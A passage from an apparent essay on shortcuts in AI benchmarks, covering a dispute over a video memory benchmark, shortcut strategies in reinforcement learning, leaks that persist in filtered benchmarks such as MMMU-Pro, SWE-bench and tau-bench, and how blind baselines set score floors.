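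In a reply printed with Udandarao and colleagues' paper, Yang and colleagues defend their video benchmark by comparing it to hiding a sentence in a long document to test how well a language model reads. They argue that a search tool would find the sentence at once, but that this doesn't make the test useless for language models. They had also assumed that a model would not know the question while watching the video, and they acknowledge that they hadn't made this clear. They accept the criticism about repeated videos and say they had left out repeated scenes to keep the problem manageable.

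Udandarao and colleagues argue that their program follows the same rules as Yang and colleagues' method, which also retrieves frames to match the question. Withholding the question until the video ends would easily settle the disagreement. A system could still pass by storing a compact description of every frame, but it would at least have to store information before the question revealed what was relevant.

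The appeal to intended use is much weaker in reinforcement learning. People who test a language model can agree not to give it a search tool. Designers can't tell an agent in training to ignore the column, because it learns only from its observations and rewards. To exclude a strategy, they have to change the environment or the reward. If a benchmark is meant to compare memory, the shortcut is therefore a flaw in the benchmark rather than the agent.

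### Does closing shortcuts ever end?

Filtering out questions that have a shortcut may not fix a benchmark for long. MMMU-Pro, an image benchmark, was filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of its questions correctly without the images, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. They argue that new benchmarks help only temporarily, because public questions end up in the training data of later models.

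Programming benchmarks have had similar trouble. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench and discarded 68.3% of them. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks chosen from the rest still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

Some repairs also change individual tasks without fixing the underlying cause. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has incorporated many fixes that users suggested. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds that the new release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the airline's ambiguous rules unchanged. Two tasks that depend on the same rule now have opposite correct answers, one allowing a workaround and the other refusing it.

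However, a tester can use the memory swap described earlier to show that a particular agent relies on its memory, without finding every shortcut the task allows. Udandarao and colleagues similarly exposed wrong counts by repeating the videos, without listing all the ways a model might miscount. Showing that the task itself requires memory is harder, because the tester must rule out every reactive policy, and that search may never end.

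A floor also accounts for many shortcuts at once. The lookup in embodied question answering scored 48.5%, so a score of 50% is weak evidence that a model used what it saw, whichever regularities the lookup exploited. But a weak baseline sets the floor too low. Yang and colleagues had tested earlier video benchmarks with no images, a single frame, or captions. A single frame can't reveal the order of four places, and their captions covered only 32 frames. At one frame per second, a 10-minute video has 600 frames, so a sample of 32 would miss all four important frames about 80% of the time.

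The wording of a baseline's instructions can change its score. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Researchers who build benchmarks often use the first method, so they may underestimate how well a model can do without the image. Better models may also find regularities that earlier ones missed, so testers need to measure the baseline again for each generation.

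The objection is most convincing for benchmarks made from photographs, conversations or existing code, because nobody can list all the regularities in them. Simulators give the designer more control. In the last version of the made-up room, no reactive policy could do better than chance, so the designer did not need to keep searching for shortcuts. This is much harder to guarantee when the agent has to move freely while it can see the cue.
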